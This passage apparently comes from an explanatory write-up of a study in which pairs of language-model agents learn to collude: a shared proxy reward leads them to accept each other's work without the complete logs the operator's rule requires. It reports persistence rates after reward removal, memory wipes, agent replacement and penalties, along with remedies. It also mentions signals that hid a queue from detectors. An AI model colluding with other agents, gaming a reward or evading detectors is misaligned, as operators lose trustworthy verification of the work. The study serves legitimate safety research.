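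The reward favours accepting. Each agent gets 10 points when its own verdict is correct and another 10 when its partner's is. If both have done their work properly, accepting earns them 20 points each and rejecting earns nothing. Both agents always earn the same total, so the reward is shared, but it appears only in their instructions and feedback and does not change the models' weights. It is also a proxy, because it does not depend on whether the agents followed the rule. Like the two signals that hid a queue from the detectors, the pair raises its score by working against what the operator asked for.

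Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both agents had accepted in two episodes. He saved 15 such histories for each of three models, then continued each history several times with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
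| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that never had a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to keep it going. These rates may overstate how persistent collusion usually is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. The type of task also matters. In a small pilot with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs continued colluding in only 1 of 25 episodes after being told that the reward had stopped.

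A penalty of 10 points for each improper acceptance made no significant difference when the agents saw only a lower reward. Colluding still seems to have earned the agents more points than rejecting, although Cahyono describes the penalty as making collusion costly. Two agents with sound work earned $20 - 10 = 10$ points each by accepting and nothing by rejecting. A penalty above 20 would have been a fairer test. Adding a message that named the violation cut collusion to 19 percent in GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 percent in DeepSeek and 86 percent in Gemini.

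Replacing one agent ended joint acceptance when the reward had stopped, because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 pairs where the newcomer was a different model.

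Here the language models differ from trained policies. Cahyono cites earlier work in which pricing programs trained by Q-learning stopped colluding when they were paired with a new rival, because each had fitted its policy to its previous rival. The language models had instead come to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, a habit that applied equally well to any partner.

New DeepSeek pairs colluded in 79 percent of episodes while the reward continued, as often as pairs that still had one experienced colluder. According to *Avalon-M1*, DeepSeek trained this model on a team reward with a bonus for collaboration. That training might have made collusion easier, but the three models compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish this.

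Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion every time, but erasing only part of the record often did not. When past messages were deleted, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, Gemini's collusion rate fell to 45 percent, and DeepSeek's stayed at 100 percent. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as they lost access to the rewarded episodes. Agents that kept the full record continued to collude at a rate of 72 percent for all ten episodes.

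The most reliable remedy was to remove the message limit, which had blocked complete logs and so made the rule impossible to follow. When Cahyono did this and planted errors in one agent's work, colluding partners accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with no memory of colluding accepted it at almost the same rates.

This result also suggests that the agents had not formed a general habit of protecting each other. In another pilot, an auditor asked colluding GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the complete log, and told them that their partner would lose points if they had not. All 60 answers were truthful. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour in return, the colluders accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases.
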